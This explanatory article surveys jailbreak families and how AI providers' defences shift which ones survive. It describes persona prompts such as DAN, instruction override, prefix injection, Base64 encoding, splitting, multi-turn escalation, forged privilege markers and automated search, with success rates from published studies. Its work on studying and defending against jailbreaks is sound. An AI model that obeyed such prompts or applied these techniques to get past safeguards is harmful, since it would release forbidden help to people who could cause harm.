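# How AI providers' defences changed which jailbreak techniques survive

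## What are jailbreak families, and how can a defence select among them?

A jailbreak is a prompting strategy that gets an AI model to give help its provider meant it to refuse. Jailbreaks target large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Providers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with crime or weapons, and some providers add separate filters. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users began using social media to share ways around its refusals. Providers have since responded with fixes for particular prompts, further training, automated screening, payments to people who report weaknesses, and account bans. These defences seldom work equally well against every kind of jailbreak. Attackers then have more reason to use the kinds that still work, so the mix of attacks can change considerably over several rounds of defence.

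Researchers define jailbreaks slightly differently. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a prompt P, which the model would refuse, by sending a modified prompt P′. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds a judge and counts the attack as successful only if the answer fulfils the harmful purpose of the original P. The judge never sees P′, because the modification may have changed the request beyond recognition. Both definitions take the trained model as the target. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines a jailbreak more broadly, as any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, including separate filters. The broader definition matters once a provider puts filters around its model, because a filter can still block a prompt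 that would get past the model alone.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden content, as judged by a stated test. The rate depends heavily on the test. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 17 attacks against nine models on 160 forbidden questions and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the answers. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, gave forbidden answers to 39% of those questions without any jailbreak. Wei and colleagues took their prompts from the providers' own lists of unsafe requests and labelled the answers by hand, counting any on-topic answer as a success, accurate or not. Without a jailbreak, their success rate was 3% on GPT-4 and zero on Claude v1.3. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the reliable comparisons are mostly those within a single study.

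A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adds that it must work reliably and draw out detailed, specific information. A non-expert trying to make a chemical weapon, for example, faces many separate steps, cannot check the answers and gets little from generalities, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is of little use. Anthropic's 2026 post makes a similar distinction. A minor jailbreak gets through a request that the filters were blocking only out of caution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic's draft severity scale of July 2026 treats breadth as a matter of degree and scores it alongside how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how easily the attacker can use it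 and how easily others can find it.

### The main families

A jailbreak family is a group of jailbreaks that exploit the same weakness, whatever their wording. The same family can include both universal jailbreaks and jailbreaks that work for only a single question.

Persona and role-play attacks ask the model to answer as a character, or inside a story, to which the provider's rules supposedly do not apply. The best-known early example is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". *The Threat of PROMPTS in Large Language Models* (Xia, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect as a false sense of authorisation. This family dominated at the start. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), pretence of some kind was the most common type of jailbreak prompt, and many prompts that relied on other tricks also used it.

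In an instruction override, the user commands the model, either by claiming an authority above the provider's rules, such as a privileged mode of operation, or by dictating the form of the reply so tightly that a refusal no longer fits. About 18% of the prompts in the 2023 collection included claims of privilege.

Encoding and other obfuscation hide the request, the answer or both in a form the model can still read, such as a cipher, a rarely used language, odd spelling, or innocent words that stand in for sensitive ones.

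In gradual multi-turn escalation, the attacker starts with harmless questions and escalates in small steps, so that each message differs little from the one before it. In splitting, the attacker breaks a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless, and either the model or the attacker reassembles them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports splitting attacks that scattered the pieces of one request through a long, otherwise harmless text and got past the input filter of an earlier Anthropic system.

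Innocent reframing leaves the request readable and gives it a respectable purpose, such as teaching, research or security work. The technique that led the US government to restrict Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 comes close to this family. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it essentially meant asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Many programmers ask for exactly that, so such a jailbreak can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary request.

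In automated search, a program generates candidate prompts, tries them and improves the ones that come closest to working. Some programs use gradients, which measure how each small change to a prompt would shift the model's output. Computing gradients requires access to a model's internals, although Xia and colleagues note that prompts found on open models partly carry over to closed ones. Other programs have a second language model write and revise the prompts. Automated search fits awkwardly in the list because it is a way of finding jailbreaks, and what it finds may well be another persona or innocent pretext. It is included mainly because gradient search finds unreadable strings that exploit a weakness people would probably not have found themselves.

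Other taxonomies group jailbreaks differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) also has seven families, but they include persuasion and "cognitive overload". Chu and colleagues sort attacks by how attackers produce the prompts, so they put gradient search in the same class as search by a second language model, while Xu and colleagues separate the two. DrAttack, a method that hides a request behind harmless-looking synonyms, counts as obfuscation in one scheme and as a human-designed "strategy" in the other. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) objects to sorting by form or mechanism and groups harmful prompts by the crime they serve, such as phishing. That may suit a security team, but the weakness a jailbreak exploits is a better criterion for studying what a defence removed, because a defence that closes a weakness should affect every jailbreak that uses it, whatever the attacker's goal.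 Still, any figure for a family's share depends on how the families are defined.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

Safety training teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues asked why models with extensive safety training could still be jailbroken, and proposed two causes. Three years later, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by those two causes.

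Wei and colleagues call one cause of successful jailbreaks competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict, so that refusing avoids harm but serves the other two goals poorly. In prefix injection, for example, the prompt tells the model to open its reply with a cheerful, compliant phrase. The model produces the phrase because it is harmless and training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions. A refusal is very unlikely to follow such an opening in the text the model learned from, so the model goes on to answer the forbidden question.

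The study tested this explanation on 32 harmful prompts. GPT-4 complied with about seven when it had to begin its reply with a compliant phrase, and with about two when it had to begin with only a greeting. An attack that forbade the usual wording of refusals worked on eight prompts, but on none when its rules were reversed to invite apologies and disclaimers. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the explanation.

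The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does, so the model can understand some inputs that it hasn't been trained to refuse. The standard example is Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the prompts. It complied with 9% when only the request was encoded, and 6% when only the answer was. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, and its reply to 91% was unclear, mostly because it could not read the encoding. The weakness therefore came with the ability to read Base64. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not fix either problem, because the conflict of objectives comes from what developers train for, and every new skill is one more thing for safety training to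 cover.

Persona attacks, instruction override and innocent reframing mainly exploit competing objectives. Wei and colleagues attribute DAN's success to its dense instructions and to its demand that answers begin with the character's name, which is a form of prefix injection. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also attributes the effect of appeals to research or education to competing objectives, because such appeals strengthen the pull towards being helpful. Encoding exploits mismatched generalisation, and so does splitting, at least in the form Wei and colleagues tested, which broke sensitive words into fragments. Splitting a whole task seems to extend the same idea, since safeguards have mostly been exposed to such requests in one piece.

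Multi-turn escalation is harder to classify, and Wei and colleagues left its effectiveness as an open question. It plausibly draws on both causes. A long cooperative exchange makes a sudden refusal less natural, and safety training covers long exchanges badly if it consists largely of short ones. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a third cause, lack of robustness, which fits prompts produced by gradient search better than the other two. Even on topics where developers did train the model to refuse, the training examples may be so sparse that a small change to the prompt makes the model answer.

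Attackers can also combine families. In the 2023 tests, the strongest fixed attack on GPT-4 combined prefix injection, a ban on refusals, Base64 and several constraints on style and format in one prompt. It worked on 94% of the 32 prompts, whereas prefix injection, the ban on refusals and Base64 each worked on 34% or less alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together. Combinations make families harder to count. Xu and colleagues assign each method to its dominant mechanism, which is workable but hides the method's other mechanisms.

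### The defences

Providers have five main kinds of defence. A patch blocks a particular prompt or technique after the provider learns of it. Safety training changes the model's own behaviour, and is called adversarial training when the examples include attacks. Classifiers are separate models that screen the conversation. An input classifier screens the user's messages, an output classifier screens the model's answers, and an exchange classifier judges each answer together with the prompt that led to it. Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules. Bug bounties pay outsiders to find and report jailbreaks. Account enforcement means watching for misuse and cutting off the accounts behind it.

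Providers use these defences in layers. For Fable 5, Anthropic listed classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, opened a reporting programme on the bounty platform HackerOne, and began keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Patches, training and classifiers change how often an attack works, while bounties and bans change what attackers look for or whether they can continue.

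### Selection as arithmetic

Selection pressure is the effect of a defence that makes some families fail more often than others, so that attackers drop them. A simple model makes the idea exact. Suppose that attackers copy what has worked, in proportion to how often it worked. Then a family's new share of all attempts is its old share times its success rate, divided by the average success rate over all attempts:

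new share of family *i* = *pᵢsᵢ* / (*p₁s₁* + *p₂s₂* + … + *pₙsₙ*)

where *p* is a family's old share and *s* its success rate under the current defence. Biologists use the same rule, the replicator equation, for the spread of inherited traits. In plain words, the next round of attempts looks like the last round's successes.

In an invented example with three families, 60 of every 100 attempts use a persona, 25 an encoding and 15 a multi-turn escalation. After the provider introduces a defence, persona attacks succeed 5% of the time, encodings 40% and multi-turn attacks 80%. The 100 attempts then yield 25 successes, of which 3 (12%) use personas, 10 (40%) encodings and 12 (48%) multi-turn escalation. These percentages become each family's share of attempts in the next round. The provider then cuts the success rate of encodings to 10%, and the other two rates stay the same. The same calculation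 now gives shares of about 1% for personas, 9% for encodings and 89% for multi-turn attacks.

The effective number of families measures the spread of attacks across families, and it falls as attacks become more alike. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of all families. Three families with equal shares give 3, and a single family that accounts for all attacks gives 1. At the start of the example, the squared shares add up to 0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 = 0.445, so the effective number is 1/0.445, or about 2.25.

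| Stage | Persona | Encoding | Multi-turn | Effective number of families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share | 60% | 25% | 15% | 2.25 |
| Success rate, first defence | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.8 | |
| New share | 12% | 40% | 48% | 2.47 |
| Success rate, second defence | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
| New share | 1% | 9% | 89% | 1.24 |

Xu and colleagues sort 34 published attack methods into seven types, which come to a little over five effective types. This figure reflects what researchers publish, and attackers may use the methods in quite different proportions.

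In the example, selection first raises diversity and then lowers it. Diversity rises because the first defence hits the leading family, which brings the families' shares closer together. The rise would have been temporary even without further defences, because when success rates stay fixed, the family with the highest rate ends up with nearly all the attacks. After one more round at the same rates, multi-turn attacks would have reached 70% and the effective number would have dropped to 1.75. An observer who measured diversity only once, soon after the first defence, would have missed the fall and concluded that defences make attacks more varied.

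Under the formula, success rates affect the shares only through their ratios. A defence that cut every family's success rate by 90% would be very effective but would exert no selection pressure, because shares of 60, 25 and 15% would stay the same. A less effective defence can change every family's share substantially if it lowers the success rate of only one.

Selection also makes a defence look worse over time, even though no attack has improved. Just after the first defence arrives, 25 attempts in 100 succeed. Once attackers have shifted towards the families that work better, 55 in 100 succeed against the same defence. The second defence lowers this to 43, and the next shift raises it to 72. The example is extreme because neither defence affects multi-turn attacks, but whenever attackers copy what succeeds, the average success rate rises unless all the families in use succeed equally often.

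Real success rates can be this uneven. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. AIM, a popular persona prompt, worked on 75% of their prompts with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. A splitting attack worked on 34% with GPT-4 and 59% with Claude, and Base64 worked on 34% with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude. If each family started with a third of attempts, the formula predicts that after one round personas would make up about half of the attempts on GPT-4. On Claude, personas would have vanished and splitting would lead with 61%. An attacker who could pick the best of the 28 attacks for each prompt succeeded on all 32 prompts with either model, so closing one family had not protected Claude from an attacker who could switch to another. Because this compares two companies' models at one moment, it shows that the pressure existed but not whether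 attackers actually changed techniques.

### What the model leaves out

The formula can only redistribute shares among families that already exist. A family with no share never gains one, and a family whose success rate falls to zero disappears for good, even if the provider later relaxes the defence. Real attackers, however, also invent new techniques. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as normal for adversaries to develop new attacks once a defence has worked, and their testing of Anthropic's earlier classifiers found ways to disguise the model's answers, as well as the scattered requests described above. A successful invention adds a family, so it can raise the effective number even when selection alone would push that number towards 1.

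A jailbreak family's share of attacks also doesn't show how many attacks there are. If most attackers give up or go to another provider's model, the shares among those who remain may stay the same even though the number of attacks has fallen sharply. Departures can also change the shares in a way that looks like selection. If the people who paste in well-known persona prompts are the quickest to leave, the persona share falls even though nobody has switched to another technique.

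The model also counts each family as one unit, however much its prompts vary. Xu and colleagues grade attack methods by how many variants of a prompt they produce for a single goal. Fewer than ten is low diversity, and more than a hundred is high. They grade DAN, a fixed text, as low and Crescendo, a multi-turn method, as high. So although the final population in the worked example counts as 1.24 families, its conversations could differ from one another far more than the persona prompts did at the start. This variation matters to a defender. Chu and colleagues found that automated attacks which start from human-written templates produce prompts that resemble each other. One of them, LAA, succeeded on every question with DeepSeek-V3, but a single filter could reduce its success rate to zero. PAIR and TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt, still succeeded more than 15% of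 the time with eight defences running at once.

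## Did patching individual prompts remove them?

In the year after ChatGPT's release, most of the visible change in jailbreaks was among persona prompts. Users posted a prompt, it stopped working for some of them, and somebody posted a new version that relied on much the same pretence. OpenAI could make a particular prompt fail, but it rarely said what it had changed, so it is hard to tell how much of this turnover its patches caused.

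### The DAN versions

DAN began as a Reddit post in December 2022. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), a student wrote it to see how strict ChatGPT's restrictions were. Within days, some users found that ChatGPT refused certain questions, including some about covid-19, even while playing the character. Others changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023, they found that asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough, so DAN 5.0 added a game in which the character lost points for stepping out of its role and would supposedly cease to exist at zero. The game put more pressure on the model to follow instructions, but it exploited the same conflict between following instructions and refusing as the original DAN.

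*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* compares four versions of DAN over 200 attempts each. DAN 5.0 succeeded 93 times, DAN 7.0 196 times, DAN 8.6 197 times and DAN 9.0 200 times. However, 50 of each version's attempts used questions about political campaigning and government decisions, which the models answered every time. Without those, DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 of 150 attempts, or 29%, and the later versions in at least 97%.

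The study's proposed explanation for DAN 5.0's low score is that OpenAI had begun to ban the older patterns. That is plausible, but the study has no earlier score for DAN 5.0 to compare with, and the later versions may have been better written. The dates don't settle the matter either, because DAN 5.0, 7.0 and 8.6 are all dated 25 February 2023, although DAN 5.0 had gone viral earlier that month. That date is probably when someone uploaded them to JailbreakChat, the website that supplied the prompts.

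### Patches and reports of patches

OpenAI declined to comment to The Washington Post on DAN. Its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told the newspaper in December 2022 that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. In March 2023 the programmer Simon Willison posted a passage describing OpenAI's adversarial training, in which one chatbot attacked another and researchers added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data (Willison, 2023). Both statements describe a general effort against jailbreaks, but neither mentions a fix for a particular prompt.

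Users' reports that a prompt "stopped working" are weaker evidence. ChatGPT can answer the same message differently on different attempts, and different users asked it different things. A refusal to discuss covid-19 might also have come from training on that topic, unrelated to DAN. Outsiders could seldom match a failure to an update because, as Chu and colleagues point out, providers often improved safety without publishing release notes.

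Tests of one prompt on dated versions of a model are more informative. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) tested the AIM persona this way and found that GPT-4 answered 78% of sensitive questions under AIM in March 2023 and 31% in June, while the rate for GPT-3.5 fell only from 100% to 96%. The test can't show whether OpenAI had aimed at AIM in particular or had made GPT-4 more cautious in general, but it does show that a prompt could become much less effective on one of the company's models and keep working on another.

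### Why a blocked wording leaves the weakness

The narrowest patch is a blocklist, which rejects any message that matches a known jailbreak. It catches only specific wording, but a persona prompt works because of what it asks the model to do, and many other wordings ask for the same thing. Training the model on examples of the prompt should block somewhat more, since the model may also learn to refuse close variants, though how many depends on the examples. The attacker needs only one version that still works, and rewording a prompt takes very little effort.

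In the selection formula, patching an individual prompt lowers the success rate of one member of a family. If attackers can switch to another member that works equally well, the family keeps its success rate and its share of attacks.

A provider that blocked everything resembling a persona prompt would also block many harmless prompts. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, mapped shared prompts by meaning and found that most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts for games and stories, which also had ChatGPT play a character.

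### A year of shared prompts

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. They counted 1,405 of these, about 9%, as jailbreaks, mainly because users had tagged them that way or posted them in a jailbreak forum. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed closely. But the label covered a wide range of prompts. Other researchers later reviewed 2,674 distinct prompts from the project's data and kept only about 900 as universal jailbreaks. Many of the rest were long role-play scenarios, each written to obtain one kind of explicit story.

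Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreaks by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and linked two prompts if their similarity exceeded 0.5. An algorithm then found 131 "communities", clusters with many links inside them and few to the outside. About 91% of the communities had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average. The eleven larger ones lasted 208 days on average and spread across seven sources. Shen and colleagues suggest that users copied and varied the prompts that worked and let the others disappear, which is roughly the copying that the selection formula assumes.

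The "Basic" community contained the original DAN and its close variants. Its first prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023, and no new ones appeared after 11 October, possibly because of continued patching, according to the study. The "Advanced" community appeared in February and lasted until mid-November. Its prompts claimed a special developer mode and instructed the model to disregard earlier instructions and to give an answer even where it had none. They averaged 934 tokens (the word fragments that models process), against 426 for "Basic". Six of the eleven large communities, including "Basic", had no new prompts after 20 October. The two newest, "Exception" and "Narrative", appeared from late May onwards and only on FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website.

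Patching is only one possible reason for these changes. Before September 2023, most new jailbreaks came from Reddit and Discord. From then on, websites supplied more than three-quarters of them each month. A community could therefore fade because its users had left the platforms where it spread. The new users may also have wanted different things. "Exception" prompts, for example, set up sexually explicit role-play, so their growth may reflect what FlowGPT's users liked more than which jailbreaks still worked.

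Jailbreak prompts grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. The added length may not have been an effective adaptation to stronger defences, because among the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested, length correlated only weakly with success (0.156), and that correlation could easily have been chance. Users may have added text because they believed it helped.

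### How long did a prompt keep working?

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the eleven large communities on 390 questions, asking each question five times. Another language model judged whether each reply answered the question. Five of the 55 prompts had a success rate above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

The success rates come from model versions that OpenAI had frozen in March 2023, so they don't reflect any later patch. The 240 days are how long the text had been in circulation, and a prompt can stay online long after it has stopped working. Together, the two figures don't show that OpenAI failed for eight months to stop a well-known jailbreak.

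In a further test, Shen and colleagues ran the prompts, along with 129 from the smaller communities, on versions of GPT-3.5 from three different dates. This test is a better guide to the speed of patching.

| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Large communities, average | Large communities, best prompt | Small communities, average | Small communities, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 64% | 100% |
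| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 61% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

The high rates without a jailbreak come largely from questions about topics such as lobbying and legal advice. The March version answered 5% of the questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 52% with one.

Prompts that were already public in March thus worked almost as well on the June version, but most had failed by November. Patching these prompts effectively took between three and about eight months. OpenAI may have acted faster on the ChatGPT website, which it updated weekly, so the table doesn't contradict the users who saw DAN fail within days. The size of the drop also depends on the prompts. With another set of handwritten jailbreaks, *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) measured a smaller fall, from 77% to 51%, across the same three versions.

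The November figures suggest that OpenAI had targeted the jailbreak texts. The model's answers to questions without a jailbreak had hardly changed, but adding one now made an answer much less likely. When Shen and colleagues attached the failed prompts to a harmless sum, the model refused that too. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised jailbreak prompts. OpenAI didn't confirm this, but the model's refusal to do a simple sum is hard to explain otherwise.

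They then tested how much the safeguard depended on wording. Introducing small typing errors into 10% of the words raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%. Machine translation into Chinese and back raised it to 60%, and paraphrases by a language model raised it to about 70%. The average prompt's rate recovered less, from 10% to at most 39%, still far below the 69% of March. The safeguard therefore blocked some variants as well as exact copies. Rewording had become less reliable but still took little effort, since an attacker needed fewer than ten paraphrases on average to beat the original prompt.

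Obscurity also seems to have helped a little. Prompts from small communities were slightly less effective than the others in March but slightly more effective in November, when three of them still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Some members of the "Anarchy" community on Discord evidently expected publicity to bring patches, because they asked one another not to post its prompts on public platforms. The prompts took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit.

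### How quickly did a detector go out of date?

A detector trained on many jailbreaks can recognise new prompts that resemble the old ones, so the rate at which it starts to miss attacks is a rough measure of how fast attacks are changing. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* with about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary requests, dated from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from the collection by Shen and colleagues. The other 3,000 came from a simulation based on 76 texts from JailbreakChat, where users voted on whether prompts worked.

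The simulation used 188 archived copies of the site to estimate each prompt's net votes (votes for minus votes against) on each day. A prompt entered the simulation on the day its net votes peaked. The researchers then drew ten jailbreaks a day, assuming that novices and experienced users were equally common. A novice's chance of choosing a prompt was proportional to its net votes, and an experienced user's chance was proportional to how fast those votes were growing. A prompt with 30% of all net votes but only 10% of the current growth would therefore have a 20% chance of being drawn next, the average of the two. The researchers attached a different harmful question to each jailbreak.

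These draws simulate popularity, and nobody observed how often people used the prompts. A user can vote for a prompt and use it a hundred times or never. The rule also assumes that users copy what is popular, so the rise and fall of prompts in the simulation can't be evidence that they do. JailbreakChat also stopped updating after May 2023, according to Shen and colleagues. If so, the later months of the simulation may mostly redistribute votes among old prompts, and real attacks could have changed faster.

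With that caveat, the detector got worse slowly. Piet and colleagues trained it on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They also compared it with a detector they retrained every week, with both set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests. The unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and 94.5% in the last month, while the retrained one caught 99.7% in both.

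The weekly retraining needed no new human labels. Each week the detector classified the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on those classifications as if they were correct. This worked as well as human labelling because the prompts changed slowly enough for the classifications to stay accurate. It worked less well when the first detector had only a week of labelled data. In that case, detectors retrained on their own classifications caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for detectors retrained on human labels.

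Retraining a separate detector is also much quicker than retraining a large model. Piet and colleagues note that a large model's safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks. Providers were still taking advantage of this speed in 2026, when they made targeted updates to their classifiers.

The detector did far worse when Piet and colleagues tested it on prompts from two automated search methods, GCG and AutoDAN, that were absent from its training data. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. These prompts also contained harmful questions, so the detector had evidently learned to recognise the style of handwritten jailbreaks more than the questions inside them.

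### Wording changed faster than families

There is strong evidence that new jailbreak wordings replaced old ones. DAN went through at least nine numbered versions by March 2023, half of the large communities had stopped producing new prompts by late October, and most of the tested prompts failed on the November version of GPT-3.5.

There is much less evidence that one family replaced another. The 131 communities are groups of similar texts, and many belong to the same family. In "Basic" and "Anarchy" prompts, users ask the model to play a character without rules, and in "Opposite" prompts they ask for a second character who contradicts the model's normal reply. "Advanced" and "Guidelines" prompts rely more on instruction override, so that family may have gained ground, although users of "Advanced" prompts still asked the model to play a role. The newest large communities also consisted of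 role-play and storytelling. Counting communities would therefore make the attacks of 2023 look far more varied than counting families would. The detector's slow decay is consistent with this, because after training on prompts from early 2023 it still recognised about 19 in 20 of those from the end of the year.

But none of these studies tracked the share of each family from month to month, and their data favoured prompts that people could copy and paste. Gradual multi-turn escalation is harder to share, since each message depends on the model's last reply. Piet and colleagues left out multi-turn attacks, automated search and jailbreaks written for a single question. If attackers had moved to those methods in 2023, these collections would largely have missed the change.

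## Which attacks survived safety training?

Safety training weakened the jailbreaks that people copy from one another much more than the attacks that adapt to a model's replies. In laboratory tests, well-known persona prompts and simple encodings often stopped working. Programs that rewrite a prompt after each refusal remained more effective, as did people who worked towards a forbidden answer over several messages. The 2023 collections largely left out both kinds of adaptive attack, so most of the evidence comes from researchers who ran the same attacks on models with different training.

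### Adversarial training

To train a model against attacks, developers collect prompts that get it to give forbidden answers. They pair each prompt with the reply they want, usually a refusal, and adjust the model until it gives that reply. Then they attack the new version, add whatever still works to the training data, and repeat. They also include harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals soon starts refusing requests it should answer.

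In symbols, *x* is a request, *y* the desired reply and α the change that an attacker makes to the request. Training looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the sum, over all training examples, of

*L*(model_θ(α(*x*)), *y*)

where the loss *L* is high when the model gives the desired reply a low probability. The sum covers only attacks that the developers have collected or generated. Whether the model also resists other attacks depends on how much those have in common with the training examples.

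The attacks that survived safety training may have little in common, as tests of a method called R2D2 suggest. During training, R2D2 generates attacks with GCG, a gradient search that adds unreadable strings to a request. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared a Mistral-7B model trained with R2D2 to the standard Mistral-7B on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The table of attack success rates also includes circuit breakers, the paper's own method, which acts on the model's internal activity.

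| Attack | Standard model | Adversarial training against GCG | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 58% | 17% | 5% |
| GCG | 89% | 8% | 11% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 77% | 14% | 7% |
| AutoDAN | 93% | 21% | 0% |
| Other languages | 34% | 5% | 7% |
| Forced compliant opening | 95% | 47% | 5% |
| PAIR | 70% | 60% | 23% |
| TAP, with prompts developed on another model | 86% | 69% | 18% |

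Adversarial training stopped nearly all GCG attacks and greatly weakened handwritten jailbreaks, but the success rate of PAIR, which keeps rewriting its prompt, fell by only about a seventh. If attackers had divided their attempts equally among GCG, AutoDAN, handwritten prompts, PAIR and TAP, then by the selection formula PAIR and TAP together would make up 37% of the next round of attempts on the standard model and 75% on the adversarially trained one.

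The comparison is imperfect because the two models also differ in other parts of their training. The standard model answered 58% of the requests without any jailbreak, so part of the drop is probably a general increase in caution. The adversarially trained model also scored lower on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, with 6.0 against 7.6.

In a later paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue more broadly that training on a fixed set of attacks fails against an attacker who adapts. In their view, adversarial training gives meaningful protection only if it generates new attacks during training, and then only against the kinds it generates. The R2D2 results fit this view, since the largest relative drop was for GCG itself.

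### Ranking instructions by their source

OpenAI designed its instruction hierarchy to defend against instruction override. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) attribute these attacks to models giving equal authority to text from an application's developer, its user and any web page it reads. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the developer's system message first, the user's messages second and text from outside tools last.

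Some training examples split a harmless request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across these levels, and the model learned to follow all the parts. In others, a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher-ranking one, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if it could not sensibly continue.

Resistance to attacks rose by up to 63%, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system message. Wallace and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data, but resistance to jailbreaks still rose by more than 30%. The test used well-known jailbreaks, many of them from JailbreakChat, so it is weak evidence of resistance to attacks that adapt.

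The researchers also placed these jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank, so the ranking can't directly explain why the model refused them. Perhaps it had learned to distrust the typical wording of an override wherever it appeared. That would also explain why, as a side effect, the trained model more often refused harmless requests attached to jailbreak text.

When a model trusts some sources more than others, attackers have a reason to imitate the trusted ones. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks that forge the markers of a higher-ranked source, and warns that training makes the model give more weight to any text with a privileged label. Nasr and colleagues saw related behaviour in tests of other trained defences, where their automated attacker usually imitated system-level text. Training models to rank sources thus seems to have weakened plain claims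 of authority more than convincing forgeries. Researchers were still working on this ranking in March 2026, when *IH-Challenge* (2026) introduced a dataset for teaching it to frontier models.

### Training on internal activations

Two other methods act on a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing a reply, and don't target any particular family of attacks. Very different prompts may produce similar activations when they lead to the same harmful answer, so a defence that acts on activations could also work against attacks that nobody has collected.

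Latent adversarial training applies the attack to the model's activations, the internal values it computes from the text, rather than to the text itself as in ordinary adversarial training. For each harmful request, a program searches for a small change to the activations that makes the model likely to comply. The developers then train the model to refuse despite that change.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested latent adversarial training on Llama 3 8B, combined with refusal training and a related method that alters the numerical form of the input. Refusal training alone reduced GCG's success rate from 20% to 4% but raised PAIR's from 9% to 14%. The combination reduced GCG's to 1% and PAIR's to 3%. Forcing the model to begin with a compliant phrase worked 49% of the time on the original model,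 14% after refusal training and 7% after the combination.

On Llama 2, the combination matched or beat R2D2 on nearly every measure with less than 1/700 of the computation. Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that got past the trained Llama 3.

Circuit breakers interfere with the activations that accompany harmful answers. The training data has one set of harmful texts and one of ordinary conversations. If *r* stands for the activations of the original model and *r′* for those of the model in training, the loss on the harmful set is

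max(0, cos(*r*, *r′*))

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so training to lower it turns the harmful activations away from their original direction. On ordinary conversations, the loss is the distance between *r* and *r′*, which keeps normal behaviour close to what it was. When the trained model starts on a forbidden answer, it often breaks off or produces gibberish.

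Zou and colleagues found that circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate across ten tests from 77% to 10% on Mistral and from 38% to 4% on Llama 3, with little change in chat quality. Among attacks that change only text, PAIR was the most successful against circuit breakers on both models, with success rates of 23% on Mistral and 7.5% on Llama 3.

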